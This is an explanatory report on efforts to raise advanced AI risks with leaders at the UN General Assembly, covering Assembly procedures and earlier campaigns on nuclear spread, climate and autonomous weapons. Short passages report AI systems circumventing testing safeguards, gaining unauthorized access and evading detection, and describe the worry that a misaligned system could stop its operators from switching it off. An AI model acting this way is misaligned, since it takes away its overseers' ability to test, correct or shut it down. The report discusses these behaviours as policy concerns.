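# Raising leaders' awareness of advanced AI risks at the UN General Assembly

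## What are the risks in question, and how does the General Assembly take up a subject?

All 193 member states of the United Nations sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote. Since 2023, researchers, former diplomats, campaigners, AI companies and some governments have used it to try to get presidents and prime ministers to take seriously the prospect of AI that rivals or exceeds human ability, including both the benefits it could bring their countries and the harm it could do. The Assembly cannot regulate AI companies or order governments to do so, but it can debate almost any subject, make recommendations and set up expert bodies. It also draws more than a hundred national leaders to New York in the same week each September.

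### What leaders are hearing about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 briefing to the Council of Presidents, divides AGI into three stages. Jerome Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a futures research think tank, and the Council is a body of former General Assembly presidents that advises but has no formal power. "Early" AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn notes that some people think it already exists by this definition. "Mid" AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself. Glenn estimates that it is two to five years away and warns that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. "Later" AGI moves beyond human control. These differences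 matter at the UN because two ambassadors can agree that AGI is dangerous while one means a product already on sale and the other means a machine that nobody has built.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains, but since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. President Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was referring to AI in general, including present-day chatbots.

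Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term suits diplomats because they can use it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intended. Loss of control is when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Operators can repair a misaligned system if they can still switch it off, so the worry is about a misaligned system capable enough to prevent them from doing so. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do something harmful, such as make a biological weapon.

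Leaders have heard about AI's benefits and risks together, often from the same speaker. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the Assembly, told a meeting in September 2025 that AI can detect a rare cancer in seconds (Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). A year later Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council about a newly found molecular machine that might be useful in gene therapy, then warned of biological weapons and of capabilities accelerating beyond developers' control. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a UN body of 40 experts, warned the same meeting of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported both speeches.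 Glenn's slides add cyberattacks on power grids and financial systems, swarms of autonomous weapons, and the loss of AI's benefits if the transition goes badly. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea raised a more familiar worry in the general debate, that AI could become a core driver of prosperity and still deepen inequality.

Not everyone who briefs leaders thinks alarming material helps. At the same Security Council meeting, Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, argued that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person raise public fear and should not drive decisions. He had reason to take the danger seriously, since an autonomous AI agent had been involved in a cyberattack on his company that July. He sees the largest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI": attackers may have better systems than defenders, and a handful of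 companies and countries may have better systems than everyone else.

UN drafters also habitually pair promise with danger. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this pattern across the texts that states have agreed on AI, both in the UN and outside it, with a sentence on opportunities followed by one on risks. Governments can easily agree on such wording because each can quote the half it prefers at home. A government's support for one of these texts is therefore poor evidence of what its leader thinks about loss of control.

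### Three things that "awareness" can mean

People who want to raise leaders' awareness of AI risk may want a leader to mention the subject (attention), to be able to describe it accurately (understanding), or to put political effort into it (priority). They can easily achieve one of these results and report it as another.

Attention is the easiest to observe. When the Assembly's yearly round of leaders' speeches ended on 28 September 2026, its President, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that AI had moved from the margins of previous debates to the center, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly concludes General Debate* (2026). He was describing what the speeches covered, and a leader can talk about AI for several minutes with only data centers and school software in mind.

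*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement that 22 leaders and ministers issued on 21 September 2026, is a reasonable example of understanding. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This is specific, and it fits what Bengio told the Security Council two days later about systems acting against instructions and trying to evade detection. Officials usually draft such texts, though, so a signature is only weak evidence of what the person signing could explain unaided.

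The same statement is stronger evidence of priority. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb head a list of signatories from 20 countries, including Kenya, Singapore, Germany and Kazakhstan, and the European Commission. Collecting those names takes staff time and favors. The signatories also took a position that some powerful governments dislike by asking UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states once AI passes certain capability thresholds.

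Governments that make AI a priority can have different aims, however. In the same week, President Trump put political effort into opposing international control of AI. President Lee promised that South Korea would set up a global AI hub, which commits real resources, mainly to spreading AI's benefits. A campaigner who counted all three governments as "making AI a priority" would be right but would learn very little about their aims.

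### What the Assembly can do

The General Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the United Nations Charter and make recommendations to member states or to the Security Council. An Assembly resolution on AI is therefore not binding, and a government can vote for it and then do nothing without breaking any rule. The Assembly does have power over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among member states and can create new bodies, as it did in August 2025 when it established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in resolution 79/325. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

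The Security Council makes decisions that member states must carry out. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and any one of them can veto a substantive decision. No government has a veto in the General Assembly. Under the Charter, however, the Assembly may not make recommendations about a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. The Assembly must also refer any question of peace and security that requires action to the Council.

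The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can speak but not vote. António Guterres has spoken about AI repeatedly. UN News (2026) reported that his message to governments at the launch of the Scientific Panel's report in July 2026 was "do not wait". The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) also gives the office some influence over procedure. The Secretary-General draws up the provisional agenda, may add any item he or she thinks necessary, and may make a statement to the Assembly at any time on a question before it. The Secretary-General cannot convene a special session alone.

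The Assembly also has a President, whom members elect for each session at least three months before it opens. The office rotates among the regions. Members chose Rahman on 2 June 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, 190 states cast valid ballots, which put the required majority at 96, and Rahman beat Andreas Kakouris of Cyprus by 99 to 91. The President opens meetings, calls on speakers and rules on points of order, but does not vote and remains under the Assembly's authority. Much of a President's influence comes from choosing what to emphasize. Rahman included digital governance and AI in his priorities when he opened his session, as Global Issues reported in *‘This is not 1945’* (2026).

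Most of the detailed work happens in six Main Committees, on each of which every member state has a seat:

- First Committee: disarmament and international security
- Second Committee: economic and financial questions
- Third Committee: social, humanitarian and cultural questions
- Fourth Committee: special political questions and decolonization
- Fifth Committee: administration and the budget
- Sixth Committee: legal questions

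None of the General Assembly's main committees has technology as its subject. The Assembly sends each item to the committee that handles its category, and committees may not introduce new items. AI in weapons would naturally go to the First Committee, AI for development to the Second, and AI's effect on human rights to the Third. The risk of an AI system escaping its developers' control does not clearly belong to any committee.

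Presenting advanced AI as a security threat can also raise the formal voting threshold for a resolution. Under Article 18 of the Charter, recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting, as do budgetary questions. Most other matters need a simple majority. If all 193 members voted, a resolution on AI and development would pass with 97 votes, while one that the Assembly treated as a recommendation on peace and security would need 129.

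Both numbers can change because they depend on how many members are "present and voting", and a state that abstains counts as not voting. The Assembly needs a majority of its members, 97, in the room to make any decision. If exactly 97 attended and all voted, 49 votes would pass an ordinary resolution, and abstentions could lower that number further.

The regular session opens on the Tuesday of the second week in September. The general debate, the series of national speeches that opens the session's political business, starts on the Tuesday of the fourth week. Heads of state and government come to New York that week, which is known as the high-level week. In 2026 the debate ran from 22 to 28 September. By Rahman's count 194 delegations took part (a few non-members also speak), and the speakers included 113 heads of state and government. Baerbock (2025) had counted 124 the year before in her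 closing *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*. A leader can raise AI in the general debate without permission or an agenda item. This makes the speech the easiest way to raise the subject at the Assembly, which is why campaigners often start by asking a foreign ministry for a paragraph in it.

### Six ways to put a subject before the Assembly

Mentioning a subject in a speech doesn't commit anyone to discussing it. For that, the subject has to reach the agenda, or at least the calendar, and governments control access to both. Natorski argues that AI diplomacy now includes companies, academics and campaigners, but that states still have the decisive say over the agenda. An outside group that wants a subject discussed therefore needs a government to put it forward, or the goodwill of the Assembly's President.

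| Route | Who can start it | Agreement it needs | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda item | Any member state | Simple majority of states voting | A month's notice before the session opens; an urgent item can come later |
| High-level meeting | Any member state, by proposing a resolution | Simple majority of states voting; in practice usually consensus | No fixed period; the resolution sets the date |
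| Special session | Any member state, the Security Council, or the Assembly itself | 97 member states, a Council request, or an Assembly decision | About six weeks by the rules; years if the Assembly picks a distant date |
| Emergency special session | Any member state or the Security Council | 97 member states, or nine Council votes | 24 hours after a valid request |
| Informal meeting or briefing | Usually the President of the Assembly | None | No fixed notice |
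| Side event | A member state or UN body, often with outside partners | None | No fixed notice |

Any member state can propose an agenda item, with a memorandum explaining it and, if possible, a draft resolution. The Secretary-General sends out the provisional agenda at least 60 days before the session opens, and states can add supplementary items until 30 days before. For the session that opened on 8 September 2026, those dates fell on 10 July and 9 August. The proposal then goes to the General Committee, a steering group of 28 made up of the President, 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of the six Main Committees. The committee recommends whether to include the item and may discuss its substance only as far as that question requires. Five of the vice-presidencies go to the permanent members of the Security Council, so they always have seats on the committee, though no veto. If the committee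 recommends inclusion and someone objects, the Assembly hears at most three speakers on each side and votes.

A state that misses the deadline can still propose an "additional" item if the matter is important and urgent. The Assembly accepts the item by simple majority, but must wait seven days and hear from a committee before considering it, unless two thirds of those voting agree to consider it sooner. A state could use this procedure after a sudden AI incident in October, for example. For ordinary items, the committees do most of their work between October and December, so a government that submits a proposal in July can hope for a resolution by the end of the year.

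A **high-level meeting** is a one-off gathering of leaders or ministers on one subject, usually during high-level week. The Rules of Procedure have no chapter on such meetings. The Assembly creates each one by passing a resolution that fixes the date, the format and the list of speakers. Any state can propose a draft, and delegations must normally have copies by the day before they discuss it or vote. A simple majority is legally enough, but sponsors nearly always hold out for consensus, because a leaders' declaration on AI would carry little weight if the leading AI powers had voted against it. The time goes into negotiating the text, much of it before any leader arrives.

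A **special session** is a separate session of the Assembly on one subject, and campaigners have sought one on AGI. Under Article 20 of the Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of members, which is 97 of the 193 states.

A single government can request a special session by writing to the Secretary-General, who must immediately tell the other members and ask whether they agree. If 97 agree within 30 days, the session must open within 15 days, with at least ten days' notice. The agenda initially contains only the items in the request, and adding others takes a two-thirds vote.

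The United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* (2020) documents a recent use of these steps, for a session on the COVID-19 pandemic. On 13 May 2020 President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan requested the session on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries. The Secretary-General polled the members on 28 May, told them on 30 June that a majority had concurred, and convened the session for 10 July, 58 days after Aliyev's letter. That date satisfied the rules, but the members had still not agreed on how to hold the session or whether the Assembly could formally meet by video.

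Aliyev had an advantage that few sponsors have, because the Movement had endorsed the idea unanimously and its members alone outnumber the 97 required. Without such a bloc, the threshold is harder to reach than it looks. Abstentions aren't counted in an ordinary vote, but the Article 20 poll requires a majority of all members, so not replying has the same effect as refusing. If 60 governments never reply, the sponsor needs 97 of the remaining 133, or 73 percent. Each yes also requires a foreign ministry to decide and send an answer, so the result depends to a modest degree on how much attention and priority governments give the request. If all 20 countries represented on the September 2026 call, which did not ask for a special session, agreed to one, a sponsor would still need 77 more.

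The Assembly can also set the date of a special session by its own decision, without the poll. According to UNODC's *Special session of the General Assembly against corruption*, it did this in a resolution of 17 December 2018, which scheduled the session for the first half of 2021, more than two years later. States used the interval to negotiate a political declaration by consensus, so that leaders would arrive to adopt a finished text. That timetable may be about right for producing a text that governments will support, but it will alarm anyone who thinks AGI could be two years away.

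Special sessions are rare. The United Nations' *General Assembly Begins First Special Session Since 2016 to Discuss COVID-19 Pandemic* counts 30 of them between 1947 and 2016, the first on Palestine and the last on the world drug problem.

An **emergency special session** must open within 24 hours of being requested, and it skips the General Committee and the Main Committees. The procedure comes from the "Uniting for peace" resolution, which the Assembly adopted in 1950 and whose text appears on UN Web TV's *Emergency Special Sessions*. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Any nine of the Council's 15 members can then call the session, with no veto, and so can a majority of all UN members (97).

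Global Issues' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* (2023) counts 11 such sessions by October 2023, six of them on the Middle East. The United Nations University's *Reference table* notes that the two most recent, on the occupied Palestinian territory and on Ukraine, remain open and that members can resume them on request. General concern about where AI is heading would not fit the 1950 wording, but an actual event might, such as an AI-enabled attack on one country's infrastructure with a permanent member blocking a response. Nobody has tested whether "threat to the peace" would cover an accident with no hostile state behind it.

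**An informal meeting or briefing** lets the President invite all members to hear experts and exchange views outside the formal proceedings. Baerbock gave her speech about rare cancers at one of these, a "high-level multi-stakeholder informal meeting" on 25 September 2025 to launch the Global Dialogue, the yearly UN meeting on AI governance. It took place about a month after the Assembly had created the Dialogue, and the formal routes are seldom that fast. Company executives and scientists, who have no right to speak in the plenary, can also take part. But the meeting holds no vote and adopts nothing, so governments leave without having decided anything, and the subject can lapse if the President loses interest or the President's year ends.

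**Side events** are the panels, lunches and receptions held around the official program in high-level week. A government's mission to the UN or a UN agency usually hosts, often with a university, charity or company that supplies the speakers and does most of the organizing. Presidents use the format too. For the corruption session, a United Nations page announced a "high-level supporting event on the margins", with interactive elements and a wider range of participants than the session itself allowed. A side event needs only a host, a room and a guest list, so it is the only route a small campaign group can realistically start within weeks. However, it puts nothing on the Assembly's agenda, and leaders don't have to attend.

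## What do earlier campaigns at the Assembly show about putting a new danger before leaders?

Governments have used these procedures to warn one another about dangers that most leaders had barely considered. Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and Malta raised the ownership of the ocean floor in 1967 and climate change in 1988. More recently, leaders have met twice at the Assembly to discuss drug-resistant infections, and states have voted there every year since 2023 on weapons that choose their own targets. The first three campaigns ended in treaties after four to fifteen years, but the two recent ones have not produced any.

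### How a subject reaches an agenda

In the late 1970s, the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to find out why the government took up some problems and not others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three processes run largely independently. People come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. And political conditions change, through an election, a new minister or a shift in the public mood. A subject advances when all three coincide, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows tend to close quickly, so someone who already has a proposal drafted does much better than someone who starts writing after the crisis.

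A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an oil spill, that can create an opportunity for action by moving a known problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and found that such events help a cause much more when an organized group is already in place to use them. The breach of Hugging Face by AI agents in summer 2026 may turn out to be a focusing event for AI, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, has already connected it with the warnings that leaders heard that September.

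Kingdon was studying a single national government. The Assembly's members have 193 separate political calendars, so windows there are probably rarer.

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who agree about causes, what counts as evidence and what governments should aim for. Haas argued that leaders turn to these experts to explain technical problems they cannot judge themselves, and may then see their own country's interests differently. The experts' influence depends heavily on their agreement, because if they disagree, each government can pick the expert it likes.

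In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in the same journal how campaigners, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, get states to adopt a new standard of behavior. Campaigners first have to persuade governments one by one. Once roughly a third of states have adopted the standard, which today would mean about 65 UN members, others start to join for the sake of their reputation. But Finnemore and Sikkink also called some states "critical", because the standard cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, was not critical to banning them.

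### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In October 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee about the danger that more states would acquire them. He argued that the risk of nuclear war would rise with the number of governments able to start one, and that the powers could agree to stop the spread even while they disagreed about disarming. The timing was poor, because the United States was preparing to station nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. The committee voted only on the paragraph recognizing the danger, which got 37 votes in favor with 44 abstentions, and Aiken withdrew the draft.

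Aiken brought the subject back every autumn. In 1959 the Assembly adopted an Irish resolution by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. In 1960 it adopted another by 68 to none, but abstentions rose to 26 and now included the United States. On 4 December 1961 it adopted resolution 1665 unanimously. The resolution called for a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to hand over control of their weapons or help others make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire any. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opens with very similar promises. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, almost ten years after Aiken's first draft.

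Most of the negotiating took place in Geneva, in an 18-nation committee on which Ireland had no seat. The missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to war, and China tested a bomb in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not present identical drafts until August 1967. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, attributes the treaty to the fact that the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and now both had an interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else.

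On that reading, Aiken proposed the deal, but the superpowers decided when to make it. They might well have written something similar without him, since American law had restricted the transfer of nuclear weapons since 1946. Still, when they were ready to negotiate, the outline of a deal was already on paper, and every member state had voted for it.

It probably also helped that the proposal came from Ireland. In 1946 the United States had presented the UN with the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Nobody could accuse Ireland of protecting its own monopoly, although its proposal also let the existing nuclear states keep their weapons, which was largely why India later refused to sign the treaty.

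### Malta, the seabed and the climate

In August 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, asked the General Assembly to put the seabed on its agenda. On 1 November he spoke to the First Committee for about three hours. He told delegates that technology would soon let rich countries mine the ocean floor beyond national waters and put weapons on it, and that no law clearly prevented them from claiming it. He wanted states to declare it the "common heritage of mankind" and to create an international agency to run it.

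Within seven weeks the Assembly had set up a committee of 35 states to study the question, and in 1970 it adopted a declaration of principles built on Pardo's phrase. The treaty took much longer. A conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973 and adopted a convention in 1982, by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it because of its mining rules. The convention entered into force only in 1994, after industrial countries had got those rules rewritten, and the United States still did not join.

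Pardo was right about the gap in the law but badly wrong about timing. He expected large mining revenues by the mid-1970s, but forty years after his speech nobody was mining the deep ocean floor commercially. Diplomats had spent many of those years arguing over how to share the profits of an industry that did not exist. His forecast helped the campaign by winning attention, but it then led negotiators to focus on the wrong problem.

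Malta tried the same approach with the climate in 1988. David Attard, a Maltese lawyer, had suggested that states declare the climate part of the common heritage of mankind, and foreign minister Ċensu Tabone took the idea to the Assembly that autumn. Other governments disliked the implication of shared ownership and changed the wording to "common concern". On 6 December the Assembly adopted resolution 43/53 without a vote. The resolution also endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies had created to assess the science.

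Kingdon's three processes fit this case unusually well. Climate scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed in 1985 that governments should start considering a treaty. In June 1988, during a severe heat wave and drought in the United States, NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming had already begun. Malta then brought a draft resolution to the Assembly. The IPCC reported in 1990, the Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, less than four years after Malta's resolution.

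The negotiators gained some of that speed by leaving the hardest part, binding limits on emissions, out of the convention because the American government would not accept them. By 2023 the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60 percent higher than in 1990.

### Two leaders' meetings on drug-resistant infections

Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Britain did much to interest leaders in the problem, through its chief medical officer, Sally Davies, and a review led by the economist Jim O'Neill. His team warned in 2016 that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Marlieke de Kraker and colleagues objected in *PLOS Medicine* that year that the projection relied on scant data and doubtful assumptions, but it still spread widely.

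The Assembly's work on antimicrobial resistance shows that a danger can get leaders' attention without becoming a priority. At a high-level meeting on 21 September 2016, leaders promised national action plans and asked the Secretary-General to set up a group to coordinate the UN's agencies, but they set no numerical target. By November 2023, the World Health Organization counted 178 countries with plans, but only 11 percent of countries reported having budgeted money for them.

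Leaders met again on drug resistance on 26 September 2024, after Barbados and Malta had led negotiations on a new declaration. This time they set a target of cutting deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million a year. They also called for $100 million to help countries carry out their plans, and for an independent panel to assess the evidence. They asked for this panel eight years after their first meeting, whereas climate negotiators had a scientific panel before they began work on a treaty.

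No great power opposed any of this, so the weak result more likely came from the lack of a visible disaster, such as Hiroshima or a drought, than from a veto or a hostile bloc. Deaths from resistance are scattered across hospitals, and doctors often record them under the original illness. New antibiotics are also expensive and earn their makers little, so a serious commitment would have required public money.

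### Autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) attributes the lack of progress to a few military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, that have used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty, so it is a party to this dispute.

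Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, turned to the Assembly in 2023 to get around the consensus rule. They began with a modest request. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), states acknowledged that the technology might help protect civilians, listed the dangers (an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, weapons reaching armed groups) and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favor, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained, according to Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023).

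Each later resolution went a little further. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold informal consultations in New York, open to campaigners, scientists and industry as well as governments. Human Rights Watch says the text contained no mandate to negotiate because the United States and a few others "vigorously opposed" one. A year later, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to ask the Geneva convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a call to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported 163 votes in favor, 9 abstentions and 5 votes against, from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

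Washington had therefore gone from voting yes to voting no in three years. It had explained its thinking in November 2025, when it opposed a related resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects the change with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The government had changed while the problem and the proposal had hardly changed, so this is a case of Kingdon's political process working against a campaign.

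The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, where they considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Guterres urged them by video to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

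The draft text got weaker over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account, though it was published by Lex International, an advocacy group, and relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning it still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

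The conference gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding until the draft is done, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, speaking of a glass "half full or half empty". One diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* took comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility".

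By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, the campaign passed the tipping point of 65 states at its first vote, when 152 voted in favor. Voting for a resolution is much easier than changing how a country arms itself, so this comparison overstates the campaign's progress. The missing critical states also matter more than the total, because Russia and the United States are among the countries developing these weapons. Supporters had enough votes to open negotiations in the Assembly itself. They kept sending the question back to Geneva, where one objection could stop it, presumably because they wanted the military powers to join any eventual treaty.

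It is too early to write off the autonomous weapons campaign, because Aiken won a unanimous resolution three years after his first draft and then waited almost seven more years for a treaty. But the trend in US support is worse this time, because the United States moved toward Ireland's position between 1960 and 1961 and has moved away from Austria's.

### Which features recur

| Campaign | State sponsor | Scientific body | Focusing event | Great-power consent | Binding result |
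|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear spread, from 1958 | Ireland | None | Missile crisis of 1962; Chinese test of 1964 | US and Soviet Union by 1967; China and France in 1992 | Treaty after 10 years |
| Seabed, from 1967 | Malta | None | None | Partial; the US stayed out | Convention after 15 years, in force after 27 |
| Climate, from 1988 | Malta | IPCC, from the start | US heat and drought of 1988 | Yes, without emission limits | Convention after 4 years |
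| Drug resistance, from 2016 | Several, Britain prominent | Requested in 2024 | None | Yes | None after 10 years |
| Autonomous weapons, from 2023 | Austria | None; a group of government experts | No single event; drone warfare | No | None after 3 years |

Small or middle-sized states led most of these campaigns, and the campaigns that got furthest returned to the Assembly year after year with a specific text. In all three cases that ended in a treaty, at least some of the great powers eventually accepted it. Agreement among them did not guarantee a treaty, as the case of drug resistance shows. A scientific body seems helpful but not essential, since Ireland managed without one, perhaps because the danger of nuclear weapons was already clear.

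These cases cannot show that any of the features caused the results. Three of the five are famous because they produced results, and historians pay less attention to campaigns that failed. In 1977 and 1978 Eric Gairy, prime minister of Grenada, asked the Assembly to set up a UN body to study unidentified flying objects. He led a small state, used the agenda procedure correctly and tried again a second year, but the Assembly only invited interested governments to do research at home. Small-state sponsorship would look much less promising if a list of precedents included every campaign like his.

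Great-power consent has a different problem as an explanation, because the best evidence for it is often that the powers accepted the treaty, which is partly the result to be explained. There are also counterexamples, such as the treaty banning nuclear weapons outright that 122 states adopted in 2017 at a conference called by the Assembly. It entered into force in 2021 and binds its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. With five cases and five features, almost any theory would find some support. Hatz notes similar warnings in the nuclear literature. Toby Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that they are reasoning from a single case.

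### Whether AI is too different

Many critics think we can learn little about AI from such precedents. Hatz lists the differences they raise most often. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, whereas private companies dominate AI. Software spreads more easily than uranium and would be much harder for inspectors to monitor. AI develops faster than international institutions respond. Nothing has produced a shared view of AI's risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

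Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where two technologies differ. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, is a warning against proposing AI rules that lock in one country's lead, whether or not AI resembles uranium. Leaders will also sometimes discuss ideas that normally sound extreme, as they did in the 1940s. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, leaders seriously considered proposals for international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, before the Cold War ended that opportunity.

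The point about private companies is weaker than it looks, because treaties bind governments, which regulate the companies in their territory, and only a few countries host the leading AI developers. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review also want governments to control the supply of advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a concentrated industry. They concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that hardware controls may fail once somebody releases a trained model.

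Governments opened talks on a climate treaty in 1990, while the evidence was still disputed. In its first report, published that year, the IPCC said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. But governments had decades of atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and broad agreement on the physics. Researchers have no comparable way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

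The climate precedent is also a poor guide to pace. The IPCC takes about six years to produce a full assessment, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. The quickest of the five campaigns took almost four years to get a treaty, which set no limits on emissions. If self-improving AGI arrives at the early end of Glenn's estimate, a campaign would have to move faster than any of the five did.

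## What has the Assembly said and decided about AI so far?

Leaders at the Assembly have heard warnings about AI since at least 2017, and member states have adopted resolutions devoted to it since March 2024. These resolutions deal mostly with how poorer countries can get computing power, data and trained people. They also endorse testing and human oversight. The terms AGI, superintelligence and loss of control do not appear in the two main AI resolutions of 2024, in the Global Digital Compact that leaders adopted that September, or in resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025.

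### Warnings from the podium

On 19 September 2017, in his first speech as Secretary-General at the opening of the general debate, António Guterres described seven threats, beginning with nuclear weapons. He mentioned AI briefly, alongside cyberwar and genetic engineering, in a passage on the unintended consequences of innovation. He called it a "game changer" for development that might also have a dramatic impact on labor markets, global security and "the very fabric of societies". The next year he warned the Assembly about weapons that could select and attack targets on their own. Neither speech discussed the risk of a general-purpose system escaping its operators' control. He came closer to this risk in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks".

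It is hard to say how many national leaders have followed him, although the data needed to count them exists. In 2017 the political scientists Alexander Baturo, Niheer Dasandi and Slava Mikhaylov published the UN General Debate Corpus, a searchable collection of the speeches that now goes back to 1946 and holds more than 10,000 of them. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate change and health, uses it to count the governments that mention those two subjects together. The share that did so fell from about 60 percent in 2021 to about 30 percent in 2024. Nobody seems to publish an equivalent series for AI and catastrophic risk. Khalilur Rahman's remark that AI had moved to the center of the 2026 debate was an impression not based on a count.

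A simple count of speeches containing "artificial intelligence" would show when attention rose and which delegations raised the subject, which would help a campaigner decide whom to approach. But it would miss a speech that referred only to "emerging technologies", and it would count a clause about school software the same as three minutes on loss of control.

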